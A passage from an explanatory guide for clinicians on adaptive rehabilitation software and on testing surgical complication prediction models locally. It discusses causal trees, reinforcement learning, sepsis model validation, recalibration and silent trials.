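Some systems let the therapist correct the movement itself. Hou, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input*, gave the therapist a second robot that copies the patient's movement. When the therapist pushes on it hard enough, the software bends that part of the planned path and keeps the patient's preferred movement for the rest. The therapist can then correct the end of a reach without taking over the beginning. The tests measured the corrective force and the smoothness of the movement but did not measure recovery.

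### Difficulty learned with causal trees

In *Modeling Personalized Difficulty of Rehabilitation Exercises Using Causal Trees*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that some stroke survivors had more trouble reaching up than reaching far, while others had the opposite problem. A single difficulty scale can't reflect this difference because it ranks exercises the same way for everyone.

To map where a patient has difficulty reaching, a robot arm held a button at 100 points in front of each participant and the researchers timed every reach. Ten people without a stroke provided the normal times, and 15 stroke survivors repeated the task in two or three sessions. A causal tree then divides the space into regions. It compares possible dividing lines, such as a height of 25 cm, and keeps the one that best separates places where the patient is much slower than normal from places where the patient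 is only a little slower. It then repeats the process within each part. The difficulty of a region is the patient's average time there minus the normal average.

Suppose a patient takes 2.6 seconds to reach high targets, where 1.1 is normal, and 1.4 seconds to reach low ones, where 0.9 is normal. The difficulty is 1.5 seconds for high targets and 0.5 seconds for low ones, so the therapist can see that height is the main problem. The software can then offer more high targets or raise the targets gradually.

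The trees explained 82.6% of the variation in difficulty, more than any other method the researchers tried. But the researchers tested only the map, not therapy that used it, and most participants had fairly mild weakness. The map also judges difficulty only by how long a patient takes to reach a target. A harness limited trunk movement in the laboratory, but at home a patient could lean towards the high targets, reach them quickly and make them look easy. The map goes out of date as the arm recovers, so the therapist has to schedule new measurements.

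### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm chooses between options, receives a score called the reward, and gradually favours the options that score higher. In *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023) used this method to support 228 patients with pain who had recently misused opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, the algorithm chose a short automated call, a longer automated call or a 20-minute call from a counsellor.

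At the start, each type of call was equally likely. Patients answered recorded questions up to five times a week, and the software turned their answers into a risk score from 1 to 7. The algorithm used these scores, the patient's initial assessment and the results of earlier patients to predict which type of call would lead to the lowest risk. If the predicted risk was the same for a counsellor call and an automated call, it chose the automated one to save staff time. The proportion of counsellor calls fell from 33.5% in the first five weeks to 16.4% after week 125, and the reported risk scores improved.

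A therapist supervising such a programme should ask what happens when patients' answers are wrong or missing. In this programme, a patient who reported taking no opioid pills got the best possible score, whether or not the report was true. If a patient stopped answering, the algorithm used the most recent week with data, so someone too unwell to pick up the phone could still appear stable. A person should call any patient who stops answering.

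This kind of learning is at an earlier stage for devices that move the body. Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, trained an algorithm on one person's walking and used it to tune a powered artificial knee for three others. It reached the target knee movement in 8 to 18 adjustments, after less than five minutes of walking. All of them were non-disabled and wore the knee through an adapter, so the result is little evidence of how the method would suit someone with an amputation.

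An algorithm that learns by trial may also try something unsuitable. *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes removing every option that breaks a clinical rule before the algorithm compares the rest. If a patient reports severe fatigue, for example, the algorithm cannot choose intense exercise. When the software's prediction is too uncertain, it chooses the lowest-risk treatment and flags the patient for review. In a simulation of 100 virtual patients with depression, this design never crossed its safety thresholds. This shows that the filter worked as programmed, but not that the rules were right.

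### What the therapist sets

The settings below are examples for a patient with a weak arm, except for the last row, which covers support for back pain. They are based on clinical reasoning and would need changing for each patient.

| Method | Goal | Permitted range | Rate of change | Stop or hold if | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-rate rule | 70% success without leaning | Difficulty 40 to 55 | At most 2 points a session | Pain reaches 5 out of 10 | After three sessions |
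| Assist-as-needed robot | The same movement with less help | Fixed limits on force and joint angle | Retune the help once a week | Pain, spasm or a large departure from the path | Weekly, with the help off |
| Causal tree | Practice in hard but reachable areas | Targets that are safe for the shoulder | One new area a week | Shoulder pain or leaning | New map every two weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | Less disability at three months | Approved options, with a minimum of human contact | One choice a week | Worse symptoms or missing reports | Monthly |

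The goal needs the most thought, because the software will adjust therapy to meet whatever goal the therapist or manufacturer has set. Goals such as "complete 50 reaches" and "straighten the elbow further" can lead to quite different therapy.

Restricting settings to a permitted range prevents extreme ones but doesn't make every setting within the range suitable. Calabrò, Crespantini and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Multimodal Therapist-Supervised Robotic Gait-Training Platform with Phase-Synchronized Infrared Thermal Biofeedback*, which describes a gait-training robot whose AI can suggest new settings but has no technical means of changing them. The robot stops if the leg strays too far from the planned path or if the therapist doesn't periodically confirm that they are still there. These stopping rules are sensible, but nobody has yet measured how quickly the robot stops, and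 no patient has used it in a study.

The programme also needs to stop other people from changing the therapist's limits. Physiotherapists who tried the knee game noticed that it did not restrict who could use the clinician's controls, so a keen patient or a grandchild could change the prescription. A review date also does little if the software keeps adjusting therapy after the date has passed. It is safer for the programme to hold the current level until the therapist has done the review.

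### When success hides a worse movement

Suppose the difficulty in the reaching rule is how far forward the patient's hand must travel, and the therapist has capped it at 55 centimetres. The patient can cover the distance by straightening the elbow and moving the shoulder, or by leaning.

| Session | Target | Success rate | Distance from the arm | Distance from the trunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cm | 90% | 44 cm | 6 cm |
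| 2 | 52 cm | 90% | 42 cm | 10 cm |
| 3 | 54 cm | 90% | 40 cm | 14 cm |
| 4 | 55 cm (cap) | 90% | 38 cm | 17 cm |

A device that tracks only the hand records four good sessions and a harder target, even though the arm has lost 6 cm of reach and the patient has practised leaning several hundred times. The cap stopped the target from moving further but did not reveal the lost reach or the leaning.

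*Smartphone-based real-time feedback to suppress trunk compensation for unsupervised upper limb rehabilitation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in 55 patients with one weak side, most of them after a stroke. The patients slid a handle around a board, and 27 of them, chosen at random, received a traffic-light warning and a sound when they leaned too far. The trunk moved 37.9% less in that group. Patients without the warnings moved their hands along shorter paths, which a hand tracker would normally score as more efficient, but they did so by using the trunk. The trial measured posture only during exercises supervised by an occupational therapist, so it cannot show whether the warnings improve recovery or work as well when patients exercise alone at home.

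Shoulder movement can be misleading in the same way. *Using MediaPipe to track upper-limb reaching movements after stroke* attributed part of the improvement in patients' scores on a reaching task to larger shoulder movements.

So the therapist should look at how the patient reaches the target as well as how often. A short video from the side is enough to show whether the back leaves the chair, the shoulder rises or the elbow stays bent. The last few repetitions are the most revealing, because a tired patient compensates more. Repeating the same test each week, with the trunk against the backrest and no assistance, also helps. If the patient in the table manages 44 cm in the first week and 38 cm later, the difficulty should come down whatever the success rate.

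The therapist can then redefine success so that a reach counts only if the trunk stays within a set distance of the chair. If the success rate drops to 40% under the stricter definition, the same rule lowers the difficulty from 55 to 52, and the programme begins to train the arm again.

A patient whose elbow is unlikely to recover may need to lean to pick up a cup, and software that penalises every lean would hinder that patient. The therapist has to decide whether the patient is working towards recovering elbow movement or managing tasks without it, and set the programme accordingly.

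### Effort, pain, sensors and rewards

*Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) says that too much robot help encourages patients to slack. It describes this slacking as automatic, so telling the patient to try harder may not be enough. Reinkensmeyer, who has worked on these robots for 35 years, knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy. One used an early version of the Lokomat walking robot, which did not actively address slacking. In the other, a robot moved the wrists of passive patients.

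*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more had smaller gains in arm function. This correlation may not be causal, since patients with more severe damage might both slack more and recover less. Removing physical help altogether also has drawbacks. In the trial by Farrens and colleagues, the robot gave one group no push, and the software made the game easier instead. This group also succeeded about 80% of the time, but felt less competent and were less motivated. It therefore seems better to reduce help gradually, while checking the force the patient contributes, than to switch it off at the first sign of slacking.

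Pain scores create a different problem, because the patient controls them. Someone who wants to finish the game, or fears losing the programme, may enter 2 when the pain is 5, and the next set gets harder. Another patient may exaggerate the pain to get a rest. A score taken straight after a set also can't reflect knee swelling that develops overnight. The therapist can ask about pain the next morning and compare the scores with other signs, such as slower repetitions, abandoned sessions or extra painkillers. The therapist should also tell patients that reporting pain won't count against them.

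Cheng and colleagues compared their camera software with laboratory motion capture in six people doing squats. Average errors ranged from 6.6° to 20°, depending on the joint or body part, while the squat game counts a repetition as correct if the knee is within 10° of its target. Some of the error may cancel out because the same camera sets the target, but not if the patient moves the laptop or puts on loose trousers. The software also kept every position it estimated, however doubtful, so it could still produce a score when a leg was hidden. Its measure of foot direction had almost no correlation with the laboratory's, which is worrying because the system also aims to retrain foot angle in walking. A therapist can do a basic test at the first session by asking the patient for a few deliberately good and poor repetitions and checking whether the software scores them differently.

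The software can also be given the wrong reward. Rim's simulation rewarded completion of the day's session, and software with that reward could learn to offer pleasant, easy sessions that patients finish without getting better. Walking time can also increase without patients getting better. *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management*, a review, describes a five-week pilot in which ten people with chronic pain walked 4.9 minutes more a day after receiving activity suggestions from a reinforcement-learning system, but their back pain did not improve. More walking may still be worthwhile, but someone should measure pain and disability separately from whatever the algorithm is rewarded for.

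### Trials of adjusted therapy

The strongest trial of this kind adjusted psychological therapy and not exercise. Piette and colleagues randomised 278 patients with chronic back pain, recruited through the US Department of Veterans Affairs, to one of two forms of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to cope with pain and stay active. One group was offered ten 45-minute telephone sessions with a therapist. For the other, a reinforcement-learning system chose each week between a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and an automated message. Its reward combined the patient's daily step count with reports of how much pain interfered with life. (The original plan, in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, was to use step counts alone.)

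The adjusted programme was non-inferior on pain-related disability, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and it used less than half the therapist time. At six months, significantly more of its patients had a meaningful improvement in disability and in pain intensity. According to the University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*, 82% of patients in the adjusted programme completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in the standard group, although a week with an automated message is easier to complete than one with a 45-minute call.

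This is good evidence that some patients need less therapist time than a standard course provides, but weaker evidence for the algorithm. Patients in the adjusted group also reported their symptoms in brief daily calls, and that alone may have kept them engaged. A fixed schedule with the same mix of long calls, short calls and messages might have worked equally well.

A 2026 trial after knee ligament surgery comes closer to physical rehabilitation but has a more serious problem with its comparison. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Assessment and Correction System*, randomised 80 patients and analysed 79. In the AI group, a motion-capture system assessed each patient and drafted an exercise plan, a therapist reviewed and adjusted it, and the system then corrected the patient's movements during training. After four months this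 group scored 68.5 out of 100 on the Lysholm knee scale, against 66.1 for the control group. Both scores fall in the band that the scale calls "fair". On another 100-point knee scale the difference was 2.9 points. (The article describes the difference in knee movement at four months as significant, but its own table gives *p* = 0.10.)

The AI group trained at the hospital three times a week for 12 weeks, with a therapist and a senior nurse at every session. That is 24 to 36 hours of supervised exercise. The control group had a standard exercise programme, with follow-up by telephone and WeChat after discharge. The extra supervision could easily account for a gain of two or three points, so the trial can't show that the AI contributed anything.

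Other researchers have tested whether AI can write the initial programme. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Personalized Rehabilitation Programs*, Gürses, Özüdoğru and colleagues (2025) gave the assessments of 40 patients with knee arthritis to the chatbots ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced, then compared the resulting plans with those agreed by three physiotherapists. The reported agreement was 74% for ChatGPT-4o and 70% for Gemini Advanced.

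Those figures are less reassuring than they sound, because the researchers compared only how often each of 50 items appeared across all 40 plans, and treated an item as agreed if the frequencies did not differ significantly. If the physiotherapists and a chatbot each prescribed balance exercises to half the patients, but to opposite halves, the item would still count as agreed. Some of the differences matter for supervision. The physiotherapists made stronger thigh muscles a condition for leaving the first phase in 92.5% of plans, ChatGPT in 60% and Gemini in 35%, even though the instructions had asked for criteria for moving on. Newer chatbots may do better, but a therapist should still check that any generated plan states when to progress and when to stop.

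Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied leaning, left clinical decisions to the therapist in *Clinician-Directed Large Language Model Software Generation for Therapeutic Interventions in Physical Rehabilitation*. Twenty therapists each described two arm exercises in their own words, and a language model turned the descriptions into software that instructed patients and monitored them by camera. The software delivered 397 of the 398 instructions correctly, and the one error was a harmless repetition. A conventional app with fixed templates could have handled only 22 of the 40 programmes. Four of the 40 deliberately allowed compensation, such as turning the body to move an object, which a template would not have supported.

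The monitoring was less reliable. It classified 88.4% of steps correctly, but recorded about one in eight failed steps as completed. It was sometimes slow to recognise a finished step, which could leave a patient holding up an object for longer than the therapist intended. Some therapists also objected that it reported steps only as "complete" or "incomplete", without describing how the patient had moved. Eighteen of the 20 thought the software was no riskier than a paper worksheet, but they had watched it with only one standardised patient (a person playing a role), and real patients may move in ways that are harder to recognise.

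None of these studies isolates the effect of adjustment. To do that, a trial would have to give both groups the same exercises, equipment and contact with staff, and adjust the therapy for only one group. One way is to pair patients and give each control patient the sequence of difficulty levels that the software chose for the other patient in the pair. Both then get equally varied therapy, but only one patient's therapy responds to their own performance. *A Therapist-Configurable Serious Game System for Upper-Limb Neurorehabilitation* notes that research on personalised games has had mixed results and calls for studies that test the components separately.

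*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes one such study, a planned trial called ADAPT that will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks each. About half will receive support personalised by reinforcement learning. The researchers will separately randomise a component meant to build motivation, creating four groups so that they can estimate the effect of each component. To separate the effect of personalisation from that of attention, patients without personalised support would need to hear from the programme just as often, so a clinical lead reading the results should check how much contact each group had.

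## Testing a complication model on local patients

The clinical lead has to test a complication model on local patients before anyone acts on its predictions, because a model that works in the hospital that built it may fail in another. A therapist can often tell within one session that an exercise is too hard, but a model's errors show up only across hundreds of patients. If the model puts one patient's risk of infection at 10% and the patient stays well, the estimate may have been right, too high or too low.

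The order of the work matters because an early mistake undermines the later steps. The lead first defines the outcome and the time window, then checks that every input is available when the model makes its prediction. Next, the team tests the model on past local patients, corrects its probabilities if necessary, and runs it on current patients without showing clinicians the predictions. The hospital decides whether to use the model only after these steps are complete.

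### False alarms and missed cases

A false positive is a patient the model flags who never has the complication. A false negative is a patient with the complication whom the model misses. The number of each depends partly on the model and partly on how common the complication is.

Take 1,000 surgical patients, of whom 2% get an infection, and a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
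|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or 14%, so about six of every seven alerts are false. If 20% of the patients got an infection, the same model would flag 160 of the 200 infected patients and 80 of the other 800, giving a positive predictive value of 67%. A positive predictive value from a hospital where infections are much more common is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms local nurses will face.

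Among the 886 unflagged patients, 99.5% have no infection. Someone who declared all 1,000 patients safe would be right for 98% of them, so the 99.5% figure is less impressive than a vendor may make it sound.

Mevik and colleagues report that MyRISK, a French preoperative questionnaire, had a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 49% and a positive predictive value of 7% when tested on 389 patients. Those figures imply that about 4% of the patients had the complication and that the tool flagged just over half of all patients. It missed very few patients who had the complication, but most wards couldn't give half their patients extra attention.

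The arithmetic assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every hospital, but they often differ. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

### What counts as a case, and when

That model came from Epic Systems, which makes the record software used in more than half of US hospitals. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Epic released it in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63.

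The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (33% sensitivity), yet flagged 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Most of those had received timely antibiotics, but 183 had not. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of a case. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one in national surveillance and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different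 definition. However, a model can accurately predict when a doctor will order antibiotics without helping that doctor.

A written definition should let two people reading the same record agree on whether the patient is a case. PERISCOPE, a Dutch model, estimates the risk of a bacterial infection within 7 and 30 days of surgery. In *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Models for Early Detection*, van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues (2024) counted an infection if staff had registered one, if the patient had non-preventive antibiotics for more than 72 hours, or if surgeons operated to treat one. The definition is broad because hospital records under-report infections. However, it also depends on local habits, so a hospital that gives shorter courses of antibiotics would appear to have fewer infections, even with identical patients.

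The time window can change the result as much as the definition does. The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, calculates a new score every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems. At Michigan, the median patient had 93 scores. When the researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, the AUROC was 0.82 and the positive predictive value 13%. When they judged whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC was 0.75 and the positive predictive value 2%, so staff would have to assess 69 alerts to find one case.

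Both results are correct. The patient-level result applies when the model produces a list of patients to discuss at the morning meeting, and the prediction-level result applies when it sends alerts that call a nurse to the bedside immediately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate such models by patient, so a lead who plans to send urgent alerts should also ask for the prediction-level figures.

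### Inputs that arrive too late

A past patient's record contains information that a current patient's record doesn't have yet. Şahin, Kwast and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of variable selection methods and predictive models*, started with 337 variables for each of 767 bowel operations at a Dutch hospital. They removed more than 170 because these recorded the complications themselves, and more than 50 others, such as the severity of nausea and daily weight changes after surgery, because of their timing relative to the complications. After they also dropped variables that were mostly missing or hardly varied, 34 remained.

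A model that kept all 337 would have looked excellent on old records but failed on the ward. To avoid this, the team can rebuild each past record as it stood at the moment of prediction, using the time when staff entered each value rather than when the event happened. A physiotherapist may assess a patient's balance at 9 a.m. but not enter the result until 4 p.m., so a prediction made at noon could not have used it.

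An input can also arrive in time and add very little. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. Once a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the doctor already suspects an infection. (Past treatment can distort a model in other ways too, which a later section covers.)

Some patients are missing a key input. The second Epic model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no count available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers set the threshold to give 60% sensitivity among the remaining cases, so the model flagged only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. Staff may well have recognised many of the excluded patients on arrival, but a lead should know that the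 model could not have helped with them.

### Testing on past patients

External validation tests a model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. A hospital considering buying a model would naturally test it on its own records from the most recent year or two.

In *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022) built MySurgeryRisk, a University of Florida model, on 52,117 operations performed before late November 2018 and tested it on the following 22,300. For the best version, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for wound complications to 0.91 for prolonged use of a ventilator, only slightly lower than in the earlier patients. This is good evidence that the model kept working in Florida, but no evidence that it would work elsewhere. Ren and colleagues name the lack of external validation as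 the main limitation.

They also report that the model matched surgeons' accuracy, but that comparison used only about 100 cases. The model was significantly better than the surgeons at predicting blood clots, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.60. For kidney injury it scored 0.66 and the surgeons 0.78, and for heart and circulation problems it scored 0.49, no better than chance, but neither difference was statistically significant. Clots occurred in 5.6% of the patients in the main test, so 100 cases would contain about six, and a sample that small cannot show that the model and the surgeons are equally good.

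Most local tests include too few complications to estimate a model's sensitivity precisely. Şahin and colleagues tested their models on the following year's 187 patients, of whom 19 had a serious complication. If a model flagged 15 of the 19, its sensitivity would be 79%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 54% to 94%. A hospital with too few cases can combine its records with those of similar hospitals or pool several years of its own, although the older records may no longer reflect current care.

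Published averages are not a good substitute for a local test. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined tests of several Epic models. According to TechTarget, it covered 22 studies, 34 sites and 2.3 million patients, and no model had an average AUROC above 0.79. The first sepsis model averaged 0.65 across 922,754 patients, but 99.7% of the variation between its results reflected real differences between settings rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital.

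### Correcting the probabilities

A local test might show, for example, that only 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the complication. The model may still rank patients well, in which case the hospital can keep the ranking and correct the probabilities, which is called recalibration.

The simplest form shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20, while a 5% risk has odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of −2.94, so lowering a prediction from 10% to 5% takes a shift of about −0.75.

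The team then subtracts 0.75 from the log-odds of every patient's predicted risk. For example, a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Subtracting 0.75 gives −1.60, which converts back to a risk of about 17%. Halving the prediction would have given 15%, but halving every prediction would prevent any patient's predicted risk from exceeding 50%.

A single shift is right only if the error is similar across the whole range of predicted risks, so the team should check other groups too. If 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the complication, the shift would make their predictions worse. The team then needs a second number, the calibration slope, which stretches or compresses the differences between patients. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept (the shift) of 0. The model understates the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients if the slope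 is above 1 and exaggerates them if it is below 1.

One avoidable cause of poor calibration is giving rare complications extra weight in training, which tends to push predicted risks up. Şahin and colleagues did this in one of their models. Van der Meijden and colleagues did not rebalance their data for PERISCOPE because doing so often harms calibration. Clinicians may want to ask a vendor whether it reweighted or rebalanced its training data.

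PERISCOPE also shows when recalibration is not enough. The researchers built it at Leiden University Medical Center and tested it at Radboud, another Dutch academic hospital, and at a general hospital in Genk, Belgium. They used data from 253,010 operations in total, and all the results below come from patients treated in 2022 and 2023.

| 30-day infection model | Infection rate | AUROC before and after | Slope before and after | Intercept before and after |
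|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden | 13.9% | 0.82 (not updated) | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Radboud | 14.7% | 0.77, then 0.82 | 0.89, then 0.94 | −0.41, then −0.06 |
| Genk | 3.8% | 0.85, then 0.91 | 1.90, then 0.95 | −1.08, then −0.02 |

Before any update, the model ranked patients better in Genk than in Leiden, where it came from, but its probabilities in Genk were badly wrong. Infections were much rarer there, and the predictions were generally too high. The calibration slope of 1.90 shows that they were also too close together. The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a hospital that looked at nothing else would have missed these errors.

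Radboud's result is more surprising because the model lost accuracy there even though the infection rate was almost the same as Leiden's. Similar hospitals can differ in their patients, their operations and the way staff record data.

The researchers fixed both problems by rebuilding the model at each hospital from local records up to 2021, using the same 56 inputs and method. They had planned to recalibrate afterwards if necessary, but retraining made the calibration good enough. Retraining also raised the AUROC, which a shift in the log-odds cannot do because it leaves the order of the patients unchanged.

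Retraining takes a lot of data and work. Radboud supplied data from 58,575 operations and Genk from 69,410, and each hospital then has to maintain its own version of the model. A rehabilitation hospital with 1,000 admissions a year can't do this and will usually have to choose between recalibrating a model and rejecting it. If it recalibrates, it should test the result on patients whose data were not used in the recalibration.

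Even the Leiden model performed weakly in two groups, with an AUROC of 0.66 for emergency operations and 0.68 for patients who already had an infection at the time of surgery. In both groups it was no more useful than treating every patient alike. Since 40% to 43% of these patients went on to have a new infection, a ward could reasonably watch all of them closely and ignore the score. According to *Leveraging AI-based prediction in perioperative and critical care* (van der Meijden, 2025), PERISCOPE comes from a start-up, Healthplus.ai, and no clinical trial had tested its effect on patients as of May 2025.

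### The Epic model since the Michigan test

Epic's second version uses a different kind of model and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. In Wong and colleagues' study of 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The researchers also moved the onset of sepsis back to the first sign that a clinician suspected it, a test the first version had failed, and the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

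False alarms remain common. At 60% sensitivity, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%, so at best about three in four flagged patients did not have sepsis. The score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's threshold.

All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients first, so the results don't show how it performs without that adjustment. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan result. A lead at any Epic hospital should find out which version the hospital uses.

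The alerts may also have affected which patients the study counted as having sepsis, a weakness that is hard to avoid once a model is live. The study counted a case only when staff had ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small. Hiding the scores would have removed the doubt, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off.

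### Running a silent trial

Staff never see the scores in a silent trial, so the scores cannot change care. The trial also tests the live data feed, which a test on old records cannot do. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that live data reflect the current mix of patients and how the department works in practice.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial of this kind at a London children's hospital. The model being tested predicts how long heart patients will stay, and it made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions over six months. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and calculated the results each month, which makes a sudden fall in accuracy easier to spot than it would be from a single figure at the end.

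The live feed matters for a model such as DESIRE, from Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Two days after stomach, bowel or cancer surgery, DESIRE predicts whether a patient can safely leave hospital. Its developers built and tested it on the records of 1,677 patients.

The model's inputs include the duration of the operation, according to Skipr's *Erasmus MC test AI om ligduur na operatie te verkorten*. If the duration were missing and the model gave no prediction, staff would at least notice. A wrong duration would be more dangerous, because the model could still return a normal-looking prediction that a surgeon at the bedside would have no reason to doubt. During a silent trial, the team can compare the inputs with the operating records before anyone relies on the predictions.

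Erasmus Medical Center's *Evaluation of Clinical Effectiveness and Implementation* registers a live study of DESIRE in 103 patients, planned to start in June 2026. Doctors will see a yes-or-no answer about whether a patient is ready for early rehabilitation and make the decision themselves. The researchers will count patients who move early to a rehabilitation area and then need more hospital care within 30 days, such as another operation or intensive care. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether DESIRE shortens stays. It is also small for a safety study, because even if 60 patients moved early and none got worse, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 5%.

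Poursoltan and colleagues say a silent trial should measure accuracy, calibration, how often the model would raise an alert, and how well it works in different groups of patients. The lead should add the share of patients who get no prediction.

How long a silent trial should last depends on its purpose. At an infection rate of 2%, a hospital needs about 2,500 patients to see 50 infections, which could take a small surgical unit years. But a few weeks may be enough to find broken data and count the alerts. A small hospital can reasonably use the silent trial for those checks and rely on past records to judge accuracy. Waiting years for a precise estimate of accuracy would also delay a model that might help patients.

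There is no agreed standard for silent trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found wide variation in how researchers describe and report them, and no formal guidance. A vendor's statement that a model has passed a silent trial therefore means little until the lead knows how many patients the trial covered, how many of them had the complication, and whether staff really could not see the scores.

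### Falls, pressure injuries and return to acute care

Most of the evidence so far comes from acute hospitals, and rehabilitation wards differ from them in ways that affect every step. The closest large body of evidence is on Epic's model for unplanned readmission. In the meta-analysis of Epic's models, the readmission model had an average AUROC of 0.70 across 145,595 patients, compared with the 0.73 Epic reported at one site. It lost far less accuracy than the first sepsis model, although three of the five studies had a significant risk of bias.

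Readmission means that a patient has gone home and come back. A patient who moves from a rehabilitation ward to an acute ward with pneumonia has not gone home, so the lead would have to define a new outcome, such as an unplanned transfer within 14 days of arrival, and test the model against that. The inputs may also differ. Rehabilitation wards usually take blood tests and vital signs less often, so a model designed for daily results may be using values that are a week old.

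A falls model's usefulness can depend on how common falls are on the ward. Of the patients flagged by the falls model from the first section, 40% had fallen, but so had one in six patients in the whole sample. On a ward where 3% of patients fall, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 14 of the 30 fallers in every 1,000 patients, along with 136 people who would not fall, giving a positive predictive value of 9%. The causes of falls may also differ between settings. Someone who cannot stand has few chances to fall, so the risk may rise as therapy gets that patient walking. A model built on acutely ill patients may instead give lower risk estimates to patients with better mobility.

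A ward whose nurses check every patient's skin each day will record more early pressure injuries than one that checks only when a patient complains, so a model could appear to fail on the more careful ward. The definition of a pressure injury should state which grades count and should exclude injuries already present on arrival.

Small case numbers make the model difficult to test for all three outcomes. A 30-bed ward with an average stay of three weeks treats about 520 patients a year. If 6% return to acute care, that is about 31 cases a year, so the ward will probably need several years of records or a partner with similar patients.

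### Making the decision

The lead should write down the pass criteria before seeing any results, because after months of work a disappointing figure can start to look acceptable. These might include a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of alerts per shift and a limit on how far predicted and observed risks may differ. The lead should also compare the model with what staff already do, since a model that finds 60% of infections is of little use if nurses find the same ones without it.

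A hospital can also approve a model for only some uses. It might use PERISCOPE for planned operations but not emergencies, or use a sepsis score for a daily list but not for urgent messages. It can also have the model recalibrated and test it again.

Testing a model on local patients should often lead to its rejection, or at least a delay. Mevik and colleagues found that few models tested prospectively on surgical patients had been externally validated, and that none of the 19 studies fully met the standard for transparent reporting. They say two tools have progressed furthest towards everyday use: the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which uses traditional statistics, and the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial warning system for low blood pressure during surgery.

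Accurate predictions may not reduce complications. Mevik and colleagues reviewed one randomised trial of the second tool, in which patients whose anaesthetists used the index had low blood pressure for a median of 8 minutes, compared with 33 minutes under standard care. The two groups had similar rates of adverse events, though the trial had only 60 patients, too few to rule out a benefit. A hospital that wants fewer complications will have to measure complication rates as well as the accuracy of predictions.

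## Errors that a good accuracy score can hide

A test on local patients compares a model's predictions with the hospital's records, so it cannot catch a mistake that is also in the records. The recorded outcome may not be the one that matters to patients, or good treatment may have hidden how ill some of them were. An average can hide poor results in a small group. Once staff act on a forecast, their decisions can make it come true. A model with any of these errors can have a high AUROC, sometimes because of the error.

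### When the record shows a different outcome

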